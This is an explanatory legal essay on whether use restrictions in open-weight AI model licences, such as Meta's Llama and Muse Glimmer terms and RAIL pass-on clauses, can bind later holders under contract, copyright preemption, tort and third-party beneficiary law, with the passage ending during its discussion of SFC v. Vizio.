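# Can usage restrictions legally follow open model weights to later holders?

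## How released weights change hands and what could bind each holder

Many AI developers publish their trained models as files that anyone can download, and attach terms forbidding some uses, such as weapons work or surveillance. Other people copy the files, alter them and post them again, so someone may get a working copy without ever dealing with the developer. Whether the terms bind that person is mostly a question of private law. Courts worked out the relevant rules in cases about phonograph records, a chartered ship, printer cartridges and packaged software. Most of this law comes from the United States, and the rules differ in some respects in England and the European Union.

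Whether usage restrictions bind later holders matters for safety because a developer has little other control over a model after release. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, observes that once the files are public, the developer cannot enforce safeguards on the copies, patch them or prevent their harmful use.

### What weights are and how they travel

The files contain the model's *weights*, which are the learned numbers, often billions of them, that make a trained model work. Source code fixes the structure of the calculation, but according to Nobel and colleagues, the weights largely determine what the model knows and how well it performs. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever uses its licence permits. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for businesses, says the holder needs separate software to run the weights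 but can do so entirely on private machines. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says that after users download a Llama model, the company cannot see what goes into it or what comes out unless they publish that material or send it to Meta.

On 10 August 2026, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a model with about 30 billion weights, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives a single command that downloads the model and starts it. A user can run that command without opening the page that shows the licence.

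Format conversion began at once. Meta stored each weight in roughly four bits to fit the model onto a consumer graphics card. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's model card for the converted files, this reduced the text model to 16.8 gigabytes, with an average loss of 1 per cent across fifteen benchmarks. Unsloth, an outside firm, was releasing its own compressed versions. Each conversion produces a new file with slightly different weights, and the person who makes it decides whether to include the licence. *Fine-tuning* changes the model more, because the holder trains it further on chosen data and so alters its behaviour. According to Hugging Face, a light form of fine-tuning Muse Glimmer requires, in practice, at least one data-centre graphics processor.

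Anyone who has the files can repost them, on the same website or another. Some people include the licence, as in one third-party conversion of Llama 2 on Hugging Face that still has Meta's licence file beside the weights. Others leave it out. This is easy to do with a torrent, because downloaders fetch pieces of the files from one another's computers and see only the text that the uploader chose to include. Cooley advises companies to check the licensing history of any weights that someone has modified or that came through an intermediary.

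With a hosted service, a company runs the model on its own machines and answers users' requests over the internet, so users never receive the weights. The host usually adds its own terms. On its *muse glimmer 30b* page, for example, NVIDIA applies one agreement to its trial service and another to the model, and notes that Meta's original licence governs the base model.

### The terms that developers attach

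A permissive licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the files for any purpose, as long as they keep certain notices. The two standard ones, MIT and Apache 2.0, come from ordinary software and cover most of the popular open-weight models. Neither bans weapons work. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, rejects terms that discriminate against a field of activity. So a developer who uses only an approved licence passes no use restriction on to later holders.

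Other developers write their own licence and include an acceptable-use policy, which lists forbidden uses. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) incorporates such a policy by reference. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) prohibits military and nuclear applications, espionage and weapons development, among other uses. Some of the bans cover legitimate work. For example, Meta says in its FAQ that an electric company may not use Llama to help manage a city's grid. The licensee also promises not to "allow others to use" the model for the listed purposes, and not to deliberately remove usage restrictions or safety measures. If the licensee breaks any term, Meta may end the licence, and the licensee must then delete the files.

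*Responsible AI licences*, or RAILs, are public licences that combine free access with use restrictions. Each contains a *pass-on clause*, which requires recipients to impose the same restrictions on anyone to whom they give the weights. BigScience, the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM, released that model under a RAIL and also published another, OpenRAIL-M. The pass-on clause is meant to bind later holders through a chain of promises, which depends on everyone who passes on the weights also passing on the restrictions.

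Some developers leave a permissive licence unchanged and publish a separate policy beside it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists Apache 2.0 and a usage policy as the terms for the company's two open-weight models. The *Usage Policy* only requires users to comply with applicable law, which they were already obliged to do. Meta did something similar with Muse Glimmer, naming Apache 2.0 as the licence and linking to a usage policy in a paragraph of advice on responsible use. Alibaba has a policy for its Qwen models, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it, so even a careful downloader could miss it. Chae and colleagues argue that such a policy conflicts with the licence and that the licence often prevails, because Apache 2.0 already grants broad rights and sets out all the conditions on redistribution. A developer could reasonably reply that the policy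 is a separate agreement, but would need some proof that the user agreed to it as well as to the licence.

### Assent and finished products in the Llama licence

A person can accept Meta's Llama 4 licence by clicking "I Accept" or "by using or distributing any portion or element of the Llama Materials". The agreement takes effect on acceptance or on access to the files alone. Accessing or using Llama 4 is also enough to agree to its use policy. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) has the same licence wording.

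A click can leave evidence of who accepted which text and on what day, but agreement by use leaves no such record. Under Meta's wording, someone who runs files found on a stranger's server has agreed to the whole licence, even if the files came without a copy of it.

Agreement by use also helps the later holder. Meta's licence is "non-transferable", so the first downloader cannot simply pass on their own permission, and the next person apparently needs a licence directly from Meta, which they can get by using the weights. A holder who denies ever having agreed therefore gives up the most obvious source of permission to copy the weights. That would matter a good deal, but only if copyright protects the weights.

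Meta's Llama licence expressly exempts some later holders from Section 2. The exemption covers anyone who receives Llama from a licensee "as part of an integrated end user product", and Meta had already included it in the Llama 2 licence of 2023. Section 2 requires a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to ask Meta for a separate licence, a rule that only a handful of companies could ever trigger. The duty to follow the acceptable-use policy is in Section 1, which the exemption does not cover. On Meta's wording, then, a person who receives Llama inside a finished product must still follow that policy, including its weapons ban.

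Meta seems to have chosen not to exempt end users from its list of forbidden uses. Its use policy withholds the licence for the multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals and companies based in the European Union, but exempts end users of products that contain the models. This is one of two rules from which Meta exempted end users. The drafting is good evidence of what Meta wanted, but it cannot settle what a court would enforce against a buyer who never clicked to accept the terms.

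### A running example

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model on terms that ban weapons work and require anyone who passes on the weights to impose the same ban. Four people in different positions then use the model.

The *first downloader* clicks to accept the terms on the official page, takes the weights, fine-tunes the model and reposts the result on another website with no terms. The *holder without notice* finds the repost, sees no restriction and takes a copy. The *holder with notice* also gets the weights indirectly and has never agreed to the ban, but knows about it, perhaps from a news report about the original release. The *service user* uses the model through a company's website and never holds the weights.

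Suppose all four use the model to design a weapon. The developer has the same objection to each of them, but the facts that might matter to a court differ. Only the first downloader clicked to accept the terms, and this person had already broken them before any weapons work began by reposting the model without the ban. The holder with notice knew of the restriction and took the weights anyway. The holder without notice could not have learned of it from the page that hosted the files. The service user may or may not know of the restriction but has copied nothing. The company behind the website has copied the weights, so it is also a holder, with or without notice.

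It could also matter that the later holders have fine-tuned weights, which differ from the ones the developer posted. Also, nobody has paid for anything, which complicates any rule that depends on a sale.

### Rights against the world and rights against a party

Lawyers distinguish contract rights, which bind only the people who made the contract, from property rights, which bind everyone. A landowner can sue a trespasser who signed nothing and has never heard of the owner. The rule that outsiders to a contract owe no duties under it is called *privity*.

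*The Property/Contract Interface* (Merrill and Smith, 2001) explains the division between contract and property by the effort needed to learn what a right requires. Two people making a contract can invent whatever terms they like, because they are the ones who must understand them and can judge whether the terms are worth the trouble. A property right binds everyone, so strangers have to find out what it forbids before they can respect it. If owners could invent new kinds of property at will, people would have to investigate everything they came across, even when they had no interest in the new right. The law therefore limits property to a short list of standard forms. Merrill and Smith's leading example is *Johnson v. Whiton*, an 1893 Massachusetts case about a will that left property to a woman "and her heirs on her father's side". The court refused to recognise a new form of inheritance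 and treated her as the full owner.

Use restrictions on weights fit this scheme badly. They are as customised as the terms of any contract, so nobody who found an unlabelled copy of Llama would guess that Meta objects to its use in running a power grid. Yet the developer wants them to bind everyone who ever has a copy, as property rights would. If a million people click to accept the licence, the developer has a contract right against each of them, but none against the next person who finds the file and hasn't accepted. Merrill and Smith call rights against many identified people "compound-paucital" and place them between ordinary contract and property.

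A copyright owner can stop even a complete stranger from copying, adapting or distributing a work without permission. But copyright gives no general control over what people do with a work, and it applies only if the work qualifies for protection. Chae and colleagues note that there is no settled precedent for weights. Ownership of physical objects does not obviously help the developer either, because the later holder typically owns the drive that stores the copy, and copying a file takes nothing away from the developer's own machines.

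### Five routes

Five bodies of law could carry the weapons ban to the later holders in the example, or stop it on the way.

Under contract law, the developer must show that the holder agreed to the restrictions, and much depends on whether using something can count as agreement. *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg* (Easterbrook, 1996), a federal appeals opinion, addressed that question for a telephone database sold on compact disc with the licence inside the box. A contract claim must also survive *preemption*, the rule that federal copyright law displaces state-law claims to equivalent rights. A pass-on clause raises a separate question of who, besides its two parties, can enforce it.

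Under copyright, the developer would not have to prove that a holder agreed to the usage restriction. But the developer would have to own a copyright in the weights, and the restriction would have to be a *condition* (a limit on the permission itself) for breaking it to infringe copyright. If the restriction is a *covenant* (a promise), breaking it is only a breach of contract.

The doctrine of *first sale*, or *exhaustion*, favours the holder because an authorised sale of a copy or product ends, within limits, the copyright or patent owner's control over its later resale or use. Whether the doctrine applies to a free download is uncertain, because the developer may not have sold anything.

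A *servitude on goods* is a restriction on a movable thing that binds each later holder, as some restrictions on land bind each new owner. If the law allowed one on a model file, the obvious test case would be against a holder with notice of the restriction.

Finally, a legislature can pass a statute that places duties directly on the people who hold or use a model, or that requires developers to put particular terms in their licences.

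## ProCD v. Zeidenberg and the reach of contract

The Seventh Circuit's *ProCD, Incorporated, v. Zeidenberg* (1996) is the leading American case on contract terms that come with a product. The product was SelectPhone, a database that ProCD had compiled from more than 3,000 telephone directories at a cost of over $10 million. Much like a set of model weights, it was a large collection of data that was costly to assemble and cheap to copy. ProCD sold it to the public for about $150 on five compact discs and charged businesses more. To stop businesses from buying the cheaper version, ProCD put a licence in each consumer box that allowed only non-commercial use. The outside of the box mentioned the licence but did not set out its terms.

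Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy of ProCD's program in 1994 at a shop in Madison, Wisconsin. He then formed a company that sold online access to the program's listings for less than ProCD charged commercial customers. The trial judge held that terms inside a box could not bind someone who had already paid for it. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, reversed. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that a seller may invite buyers to accept by conduct and decide what conduct counts. ProCD's program displayed the licence on the screen and would not continue until the user indicated acceptance, and a buyer who disliked the terms could return the box for a refund. Zeidenberg kept using the program, so the terms bound him.

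The court assumed that copyright did not protect the telephone listings, which left ProCD with only its contract. Copyright may not protect model weights either. Under the reasoning in *ProCD*, a developer can enforce a use restriction against someone who accepted it, even if the developer owns no copyright in the weights.

### The finder in the street

Easterbrook added that the licence would not affect someone who found a copy of SelectPhone in the street, although copyright would still limit that person's freedom to copy the search program. Nobody in the case had found a copy, so the remark was not part of the holding, but the holding depends on the same reasoning. Zeidenberg had argued that federal copyright law displaced the licence. Easterbrook answered that copyright restricts everyone, whereas a contract generally affects only its parties, which he could not have said if the licence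 also bound the finder.

Most later holders of weights are in the finder's position because they have agreed to nothing. In their law review article *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue that developers of open-weight models have a harder problem than companies that only offer a hosted service, because an open-weight licence invites people to share the files.

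Someone who found a copy of SelectPhone would at least have seen the licence on screen when they ran the program, though the court did not discuss whether clicking past it would count as agreement. A developer of weights cannot build in such a screen, because the files hold only numbers and the holder can load them with someone else's software.

Zeidenberg bought the boxes, but his company was legally separate from him, so the case might have tested the rule that a contract does not bind strangers to it. Zeidenberg did not argue, however, that the company was free of the licence. The company had copied ProCD's search program onto its hard disk, and without the licence it would have had no permission to do so, which would have exposed it to a copyright claim. A developer whose weights have no copyright could not make that claim against a later holder.

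The developer and the holder can be in privity without dealing with each other in person. An employee can accept terms for an employer, and a company that takes over another business can take on its contracts. But a person does not take on someone else's promise merely by receiving a copy of a file.

### Notice, assent and consideration

A developer can try to avoid the privity rule by arguing that the later holder made a new contract directly with the developer. Meta attempts this with its clause about agreement by use. For such a contract, American law generally requires that the holder had notice of the terms, assented to them, and received something (*consideration*) in exchange for the promise.

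*Specht v. Netscape Communications Corp.* (2002) concerned whether people who downloaded a free program had notice of its licence terms. Netscape offered the program, SmartDownload, through a button on a web page that mentioned the licence only further down, where visitors had to scroll to see it. Some users sued, alleging that the program secretly reported on their internet activity, and Netscape relied on an arbitration clause in the licence. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, refused to enforce the clause. It held that a reasonably prudent user would not have learned of the terms before clicking, so clicking to download the program was not agreement to them.

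In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble Inc.* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, went further. Barnes & Noble had cancelled Kevin Nguyen's order for two heavily discounted tablets. When he sued, the company pointed to the arbitration clause in its terms of use. Every page of the site had a link to the terms, sometimes near the buttons he had to click. The court held that a visible link, even near a button, does not bind customers if nothing tells them they are agreeing to the terms and they do nothing to show agreement. Lawyers call such terms *browsewrap*, as opposed to *clickwrap*, which users must click to accept.

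The result changes if the user actually knew the terms. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (Northern District of California, 2024), the social media company X sued Bright Data, a business that collected public posts and sold the data. Bright Data said it had closed its account and no longer had an agreement with X. Judge William Alsup held that the terms still bound Bright Data because it knew they forbade automated collection and went on collecting. He thought the ordinary rules on notice should protect many visitors to the site, but not a sophisticated business that actually knew the terms.

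A developer would cite the Bright Data ruling against the holder with notice. But Bright Data kept going back to X's own servers, and X could set terms for what it supplied each time. The holder took the weights from a repost and received nothing from the developer. That is hard to treat as acceptance of the developer's offer, since a person can know that someone wants their agreement without giving it. Henderson and Lemley criticise the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Consumer Contracts* for treating a visit to a website as acceptance of its terms, but even the Restatement would require a visit to the developer's site.

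Consideration raises a similar problem. The first downloader receives files from the developer and promises in return to follow the restrictions, which is a sufficient exchange even without payment. The later holder already has the files, so the developer can offer only permission to use them. That permission has value if copyright would otherwise forbid some of what the holder wants to do. Without copyright, the holder doesn't need permission, and the developer has given nothing in return for the promise.

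### A gate, a licence file and a bare repost

The strongest arrangement for the developer is a click-through gate, where nobody can download the files without clicking to accept the terms. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta and the image-model developer Stability AI both use one on their official repositories. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) cites a study in which only 0.2 per cent of internet users opened the linked terms, but courts treat online terms as contracts anyway. The developer would still have to prove who clicked, which could be difficult if the person used a false name.

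A licence file in the repository is weaker evidence of agreement than a required acceptance step, because a downloader may never open the file. That resembles *Specht*. In *ProCD*, the box announced the licence and the program made users accept it before they could continue, whereas a licence file cannot require acceptance. The developer could still argue that *ProCD* is the better comparison, because the terms arrived with the model and anyone who objected could delete the files.

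The outcome may depend on whether the user knew the licence terms. A company whose lawyers read the licence before it uses the model has actual knowledge of them. On Judge Alsup's reasoning, continued use could then bind the company to those terms, at least if the files came from the developer's own repository. A hobbyist who never opened the licence has a better defence.

If someone reposts the weights without a licence file, the developer has none of the three elements against a later holder. That holder had no notice of the terms, did nothing to accept them and received nothing from the developer. A clause that treats use as agreement does not help the developer, because the holder has never seen it.

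### Preemption and the extra element

Section 301(a) of the Copyright Act may preempt even a restriction that someone plainly accepted. The test is whether the contract right is equivalent to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy, adapt or distribute a work. Most courts therefore look for an *extra element*, something the plaintiff must prove for a contract claim but not for a copyright claim. According to Henderson and Lemley, the element must also make the contract claim different in kind from an infringement claim.

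Under *ProCD*, the agreement is in effect the extra element, so copyright law almost never preempts an ordinary contract claim. Many courts follow that approach, but the Second Circuit did not in *Genius Media Group Inc. v. Google LLC* (2022). Genius runs a website where music fans transcribe song lyrics. It alleged that LyricFind had copied the transcriptions and licensed them to Google, which showed them in search results. Genius had only a licence to display the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms of service. The court held that Genius was really seeking control over reproduction, which copyright already governs, and that proof of agreement and consideration did not make the claim different in kind from a copyright claim.

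Genius had also argued that its transcriptions were too unoriginal for copyright to protect. The court replied that preemption covers a work of the general type copyright covers, even if that particular work does not qualify for protection. A developer therefore cannot avoid preemption in that circuit simply by conceding that copyright does not protect weights. It could instead argue that weights are a method or process and so fall outside the subject matter of copyright. The Eleventh Circuit used similar reasoning about ideas in *Dunlap v. G&L Holding Group, Inc.* (2004). Henderson and Lemley consider that decision inconsistent with the statute and hope other courts will ignore it.

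The ruling in *Genius* is a summary order, which has no precedential effect, and the judges limited it to the facts Genius had pleaded. Genius asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Court invited the federal government's views and then refused, according to the docket on Certpool. That refusal left the disagreement between the appeals courts in place.

In the running example, the *Genius* test leaves the pass-on clause, which is supposed to carry the weapons ban to later holders, more exposed to preemption than the ban itself. The ban concerns the purpose for which someone uses the model. Running a model involves some copying inside the computer, but the developer's complaint would be about the weapons work, which copyright's exclusive rights don't cover. The pass-on clause concerns distribution, which is an exclusive right, so a court could find the clause equivalent to copyright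 and still enforce the ban. The developer would answer that the clause allows distribution and only adds a duty to attach the terms, and that answer may well succeed.

The obstacle to X's complaint against Bright Data was a different doctrine, *conflict preemption*, under which state law must give way if it obstructs the purposes of a federal statute. As Henderson and Lemley recount, Judge Alsup thought X was using its terms to build a private copyright system. His reasons were that X wanted to exclude others from posts in which it held only a non-exclusive licence, that its terms left no room for fair use, and that they restricted material Congress had left free for everyone. He distinguished a negotiated contract between two sophisticated parties from the standard terms that X imposed on hundreds of millions of users.

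Law professor Guy Rub welcomed the decision in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog. He pointed out that conflict preemption let Judge Alsup avoid a series of Ninth Circuit rulings that had refused to preempt contract claims under Section 301(a). In November 2024, Judge Alsup let X pursue claims about access to its servers but again held that the Copyright Act preempted its scraping claims, according to MLex's *California federal judge limits X Corp. data-scraping case to claims over access* (2024). No appeals court appears to have reviewed either ruling, and neither binds other judges.

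Judge Alsup's reasoning poses a problem for a developer that treats use of the weights as agreement to its terms. Judge Easterbrook held that copyright law did not preempt ProCD's licence because the licence bound only its parties. If a developer persuades a court that anyone who runs the weights has accepted the terms, the contract starts to work like a right against the world, and the defence against preemption gets weaker.

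European law can give a different answer. Hansen, Xu and Samberg's *Contractual Override* contrasts the European Union's rules with those of the United States, which has no clear statutory provisions to stop contracts from overriding copyright exceptions. But the EU's safeguards for users depend on the material. In *Ryanair Ltd v PR Aviation BV* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that if a database has neither copyright nor the special EU database right, the Database Directive does not stop its owner from restricting use by contract, although national law still can. So in Europe a lack of intellectual property rights may leave the developer freer to set contract terms, whereas in *Genius* it made no difference.

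### Bans on harmful use and bans on competition

Henderson and Lemley expect bans on harmful use to survive preemption more often than bans on competition. A typical ban on competition forbids customers from training a rival model on a system's output. Henderson and Lemley compare such a ban with *Genius*, because the developer is trying to control copying of material it probably doesn't own. A judge may also be unsympathetic to a developer that trained its own model on other people's work and claimed fair use.

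Bans on harmful use usually protect other interests, such as privacy or public safety. Henderson and Lemley draw on cases about the commercial use of people's likenesses. In *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001), a clothing company used a photograph of surfers in its advertising and sold copies of the shirts they wore in it. The Ninth Circuit allowed the surfers' claim to proceed because they objected to the use of their identities, not just to republication of the photograph. A developer could similarly say that it objects to the use of its model to make a weapon and has no complaint about the copying.

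That argument should work reasonably well under the extra-element test, but conflict preemption is harder to predict. Judge Alsup held it against X that the company sold access to the same data it was trying to withhold. A developer that gives away its weights and bans weapons work has no such commercial motive. But the developer would still be using standard terms to control material that copyright may leave free to use, which was one of Alsup's main objections to X's terms.

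Henderson and Lemley suggest that courts could treat bans on harmful use like state privacy laws, which Judge Alsup said should escape preemption. One weakness in the comparison is that privacy laws are passed by a legislature, while a developer alone decides which uses to ban. A judge who would readily enforce a ban on weapons work might hesitate to enforce Meta's ban on helping to run a city's power grid. Some terms described as responsible use also come close to copyright, such as a promise not to infringe other people's intellectual property. The category is therefore only a rough guide to which terms would survive, and Henderson and Lemley accept that even responsible-use terms would be vulnerable to preemption if other courts adopted Judge Alsup's approach.

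Their prediction also had little direct evidence behind it. When they wrote, they knew of no model developer that had sued for damages or an injunction under such terms, although some had suspended accounts. They suspect that developers hesitate partly because developers themselves collect data from other people's websites, often against those sites' terms. If a developer won a broad ruling on online terms, other companies could use the ruling against it.

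### Inducing someone else's breach

The developer may have a claim in tort against a person who never agreed to anything. Someone who knowingly causes another person to break a contract can be liable to the other party to that contract. Judge Alsup set out the five elements in California:

- a valid contract between the plaintiff and a third party;
- the defendant's knowledge of the contract;
- intentional acts designed to induce a breach or disrupt the relationship;
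- an actual breach or disruption;
- resulting damage.

In the running example, the contract would be between the developer and the first downloader, and the defendant would be a later holder. A holder who did not know of the contract cannot be liable. In the English case *OBG Ltd v Allan* (2007), the House of Lords required the defendant to realise that the act would cause a breach, although deliberately choosing not to find out can count as knowledge.

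Bright Data sold tools for collecting data from X. Judge Alsup accepted at an early stage of the case that some of its customers had agreed to X's terms and that Bright Data had induced them to break those terms. The part of the claim about automated access failed because X had not alleged any damage from it. A developer could bring a similar claim against someone who pays a licensee to strip the terms from a model and hand it over, or who runs a website that asks people to upload restricted models without their licences.

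The holder with notice did not induce the first downloader's breach, which was complete once the weights were posted without the ban, before the holder arrived. The developer might argue that the breach continues while the repost stays online. Even then, taking advantage of someone else's breach does not normally count as inducing it. A warning letter from the developer would establish the holder's knowledge from that date, but would not make the holder responsible for what the first downloader had already done.

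The interference tort does not avoid preemption either. Judge Alsup held that copyright law preempted the part of X's interference claim that concerned scraping. When it dismissed an unfair-competition claim in *Genius*, the Second Circuit said that elements such as awareness or intent do not change the nature of a claim about copying. The developer would therefore do better to allege that the defendant induced someone to do weapons work than to allege that the defendant induced someone to share the files.

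### Damages and injunctions

Contract damages normally compensate the plaintiff for what it lost through the breach. ProCD could point to the higher price it charged commercial users. A developer that gives away its weights loses no sale when someone breaks the weapons ban, and people injured by a weapon are not parties to the contract. The developer might claim the cost of an investigation, or a lost fee if it sells licences for the forbidden use. Harm to its reputation would be hard to measure, and Judge Alsup dismissed X's brief references to such harm as too conclusory. He noted that nominal damages may sometimes be available in California without proof of actual loss, but such a small sum would deter few people.

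A developer could write a fixed payment into the licence, but American courts will not enforce a sum that is a penalty rather than a reasonable estimate of loss. English courts can, in exceptional cases, order the defendant to hand over profits from a breach. The House of Lords did so in *Attorney General v Blake* (2000), after a former intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union published his memoirs in breach of an undertaking. That remedy would not help against someone who made no money from the model.

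An injunction is usually more useful to the developer than damages. ProCD asked for one to stop further distribution of its listings, and the Seventh Circuit sent the case back with instructions to enter judgment for the company. American courts generally require proof of irreparable harm for which money would be inadequate, and they also consider the hardship to each side and the public interest. The difficulty of calculating damages helps the developer show that money would be inadequate, and few judges would see a public benefit in letting the weapons work continue.

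A court might also order the defendant to delete the files, as Meta's licence requires once Meta ends it. This would be *specific performance*, an order to do what one promised. Meeker (2024), in *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues*, describes it as a rare remedy even in contract cases. An injunction binds the defendant and people who knowingly act with the defendant, but not a stranger who has another copy. Many other people may have the weights by the time the developer has identified the first downloader and obtained an order.

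Rub reached a related conclusion in *Contractual Control over Information Goods after ML Genius v. Google*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog. He wrote that contract law still gives companies considerable control over information but is less useful for restricting large numbers of small users.

### The four users

The first downloader is the easiest to sue. A court that follows *ProCD* would probably enforce the weapons ban against this person even if the weights have no copyright. The developer could also sue over the repost, although a court that follows *Genius* might dismiss that claim because it concerns distribution. The developer is more likely to win an order to stop the weapons work and take down the repost than a large award of damages.

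A holder without notice of the terms is in the same position as someone who finds a copy in the street. The holder has no contract with the developer and cannot be liable for inducing the breach of a contract they did not know about. If the developer later sends the holder the terms, continuing to use files already on the holder's own computer probably does not count as accepting them.

The holder with notice is probably not bound by the contract either, but that depends more on the facts. Someone who had clicked to accept the terms on the official page could still be bound, because terms can be drafted to cover copies from any source. Someone who asked the first downloader to post the weights without the ban could be liable for inducing the breach. If the holder merely knew of the ban and found the files already online, neither claim is likely to succeed.

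The service user may well have a contract with the company that runs the website. Newman and Sawicki found terms attached to all 86 generative AI tools in their sample. If the website's terms ban weapons work, the company can close the user's account or sue. The developer is not a party to that agreement and would have to show that the law lets an outsider enforce it. If the company took its copy from the unlabelled repost, it never promised the developer that it would impose the ban on its users.

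## Pass-on clauses, and SFC v. Vizio on who can enforce them

Responsible AI licences try to bind later holders by contract, obliging each holder to impose restrictions such as the weapons ban on the next one. The GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers the core of the Linux operating system and much other free software, instead gives every recipient a licence directly from the original author. In both cases, somebody has to be able to sue when a holder ignores the terms. *SFC v. Vizio*, a California lawsuit about smart televisions, tests whether someone who did not grant the licence can sue.

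### What the BLOOM and Stable Diffusion licences require

BigScience's licence for BLOOM dates from May 2022. Three months later, the developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion released it under an adapted version, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M. Each licence has an attached list of banned uses, and both lists include breaking any applicable law, harming minors, spreading false information to hurt others, harassment, giving medical advice, and fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights. BLOOM's list also bans impersonation and publishing generated text without stating that a machine produced it. Neither list mentions weapons, so using the models to design them would break these licences only if the work was illegal or came under another item.

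The pass-on clause lets holders share the model "provided that" they put the use restrictions into any legal agreement that governs it, as "an enforceable provision", tell recipients that the restrictions apply, and give them a copy of the licence. Offering the model as a hosted service counts as distribution, so a company that runs a website on Stable Diffusion must bind even visitors who never receive the weights to the restrictions.

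Modified models stay under the same restrictions. People who fine-tune a model may license their changes on their own terms, but they have to keep the list of banned uses. The licences also cover a separate model trained on the original's output to behave similarly. Such a model may contain none of the original weights, so the original developer would probably have to rely on contract alone to control it.

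According to its preamble, the Stable Diffusion licence is meant to balance open and responsible AI development, and it includes use restrictions so that the licensor can enforce the licence if someone misuses the model. However, the pass-on clause does not specify who may enforce the restrictions once a holder has copied them into a new agreement.

### A chain of promises or a direct licence

That omission matters once the weights have changed hands twice. Suppose the first downloader keeps the ban and makes a second person accept it, and the second person then reposts the weights with no terms. The first downloader has done everything the licence requires. The second person has broken a promise, but may have made it only to the first downloader, who has little reason to pay for a lawsuit. The developer has a reason to sue but was not a party to that agreement.

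These licences reduce the problem by requiring holders to pass on the original licence and by defining the licensee to include anyone who uses the model. The second person may therefore also have accepted the developer's licence, if they saw it and did something that counts as assent.

Version 2 of the GPL addresses the problem more directly by automatically giving each recipient a licence from the original licensor whenever someone redistributes the program. Distributors may not add restrictions and are not responsible for making others comply. The licensor can therefore deal directly with every holder, however many people the copy passed through.

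This arrangement depends on copyright. The GPL states that recipients don't have to accept it, but that nothing else gives them permission to modify or distribute the program. It doesn't restrict running the program. A ban on weapons work, by contrast, has to bind people who only run the model, and if copyright doesn't cover the weights, those people don't need a licence.

If a holder passes on the weights without the terms, neither arrangement binds a recipient who doesn't know the terms exist. In a chain of promises, that recipient has promised nothing, and neither has anyone who copies from them. With a direct licence, the developer's offer stays open to the recipient, but they cannot accept an offer they have never heard of. The one advantage of the direct licence is that a holder who later learns of the terms and wants permission can get it from the developer without tracing every earlier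 transfer.

The developer can still sue whoever dropped the terms, if that person had accepted the licence. Under the GPL, a distributor who breaks the licence also loses their rights under it, while recipients who comply keep theirs.

Recipients also have less reason to complain about missing use restrictions than about missing source code. The source code for GPL software is valuable to them, while use restrictions mostly limit what they can do with a model. A developer who uses a pass-on clause for safety therefore can't expect later holders to report that the terms are missing.

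### Who can sue on other people's contract

American law lets an outsider, called a *third-party beneficiary*, enforce a contract that the parties made for the outsider's benefit. In the classic case, *Seaver v. Ransom* (New York, 1918), a judge named Beman promised his dying wife that he would leave money to her niece Marion in his will, but he did not. Marion could sue on the promise even though she had made no contract with him. The wife's estate could also have sued, but it would have paid the costs while Marion received the money.

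California uses a three-part test from *Goonewardene v. ADP, LLC* (2019). The outsider must show:

- that they would in fact benefit from the contract;
- that giving them this benefit was a motivating purpose of the contracting parties;
- that letting them sue fits the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations.

In *Goonewardene*, an employee sued the payroll company her employer had hired. The California Supreme Court rejected her contract claim because the employer had hired the company to make its own payroll easier to run, and could itself sue if the company did the work badly.

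In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract expressly permits it. The outsider can also enforce a term that purports to benefit them, unless the contract shows that the parties did not intend the outsider to enforce it. In both cases, the contract must identify the outsider by name, as a member of a class or by description.

Under these rules, if the first downloader makes the next holder accept the weapons ban, the developer could sue that holder as a beneficiary of the agreement between the two. The pass-on clause is good evidence that the agreement included the ban for the developer's benefit. The claim would be much safer if the agreement also named the developer as entitled to enforce the ban. The developer might similarly sue a user who accepted the ban in an online service's terms, although companies often write terms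 that exclude any rights for outsiders.

### A television buyer asks for source code

The Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) is a New York nonprofit that promotes free software. According to PPC Land's trade-press article *The Vizio open source trial that could shake the smart TV*, an SFC employee bought a Vizio television in March 2018. It ran Linux but came without the source code, the human-readable text that programmers edit. Version 2 of the GPL requires anyone who distributes a covered program in executable form to include the source code or a written offer to supply it. Vizio eventually sent SFC six versions, but SFC alleges that none of them would fully compile into a working program. Vizio stopped replying in early 2020. SFC bought three more televisions in July 2021 and sued that October.

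The Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) sued as a buyer, not as a copyright owner. Its *Current Status of Vizio Case* explains that SFC asked for no money, only for an order that Vizio produce the complete source code. A note by the law firm DLA Piper, *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024), points out that copyright holders had brought all the earlier American cases over these licences.

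Vizio moved the case to federal court, arguing that copyright law completely preempted the claim. In May 2022, Judge Josephine Staton sent it back to the state court. She reasoned that copyright gives no one a right to receive source code, so Vizio's promise to provide it was the extra element that a contract claim needs to escape preemption. Her ruling did not bind the state court, and Vizio raised preemption again there.

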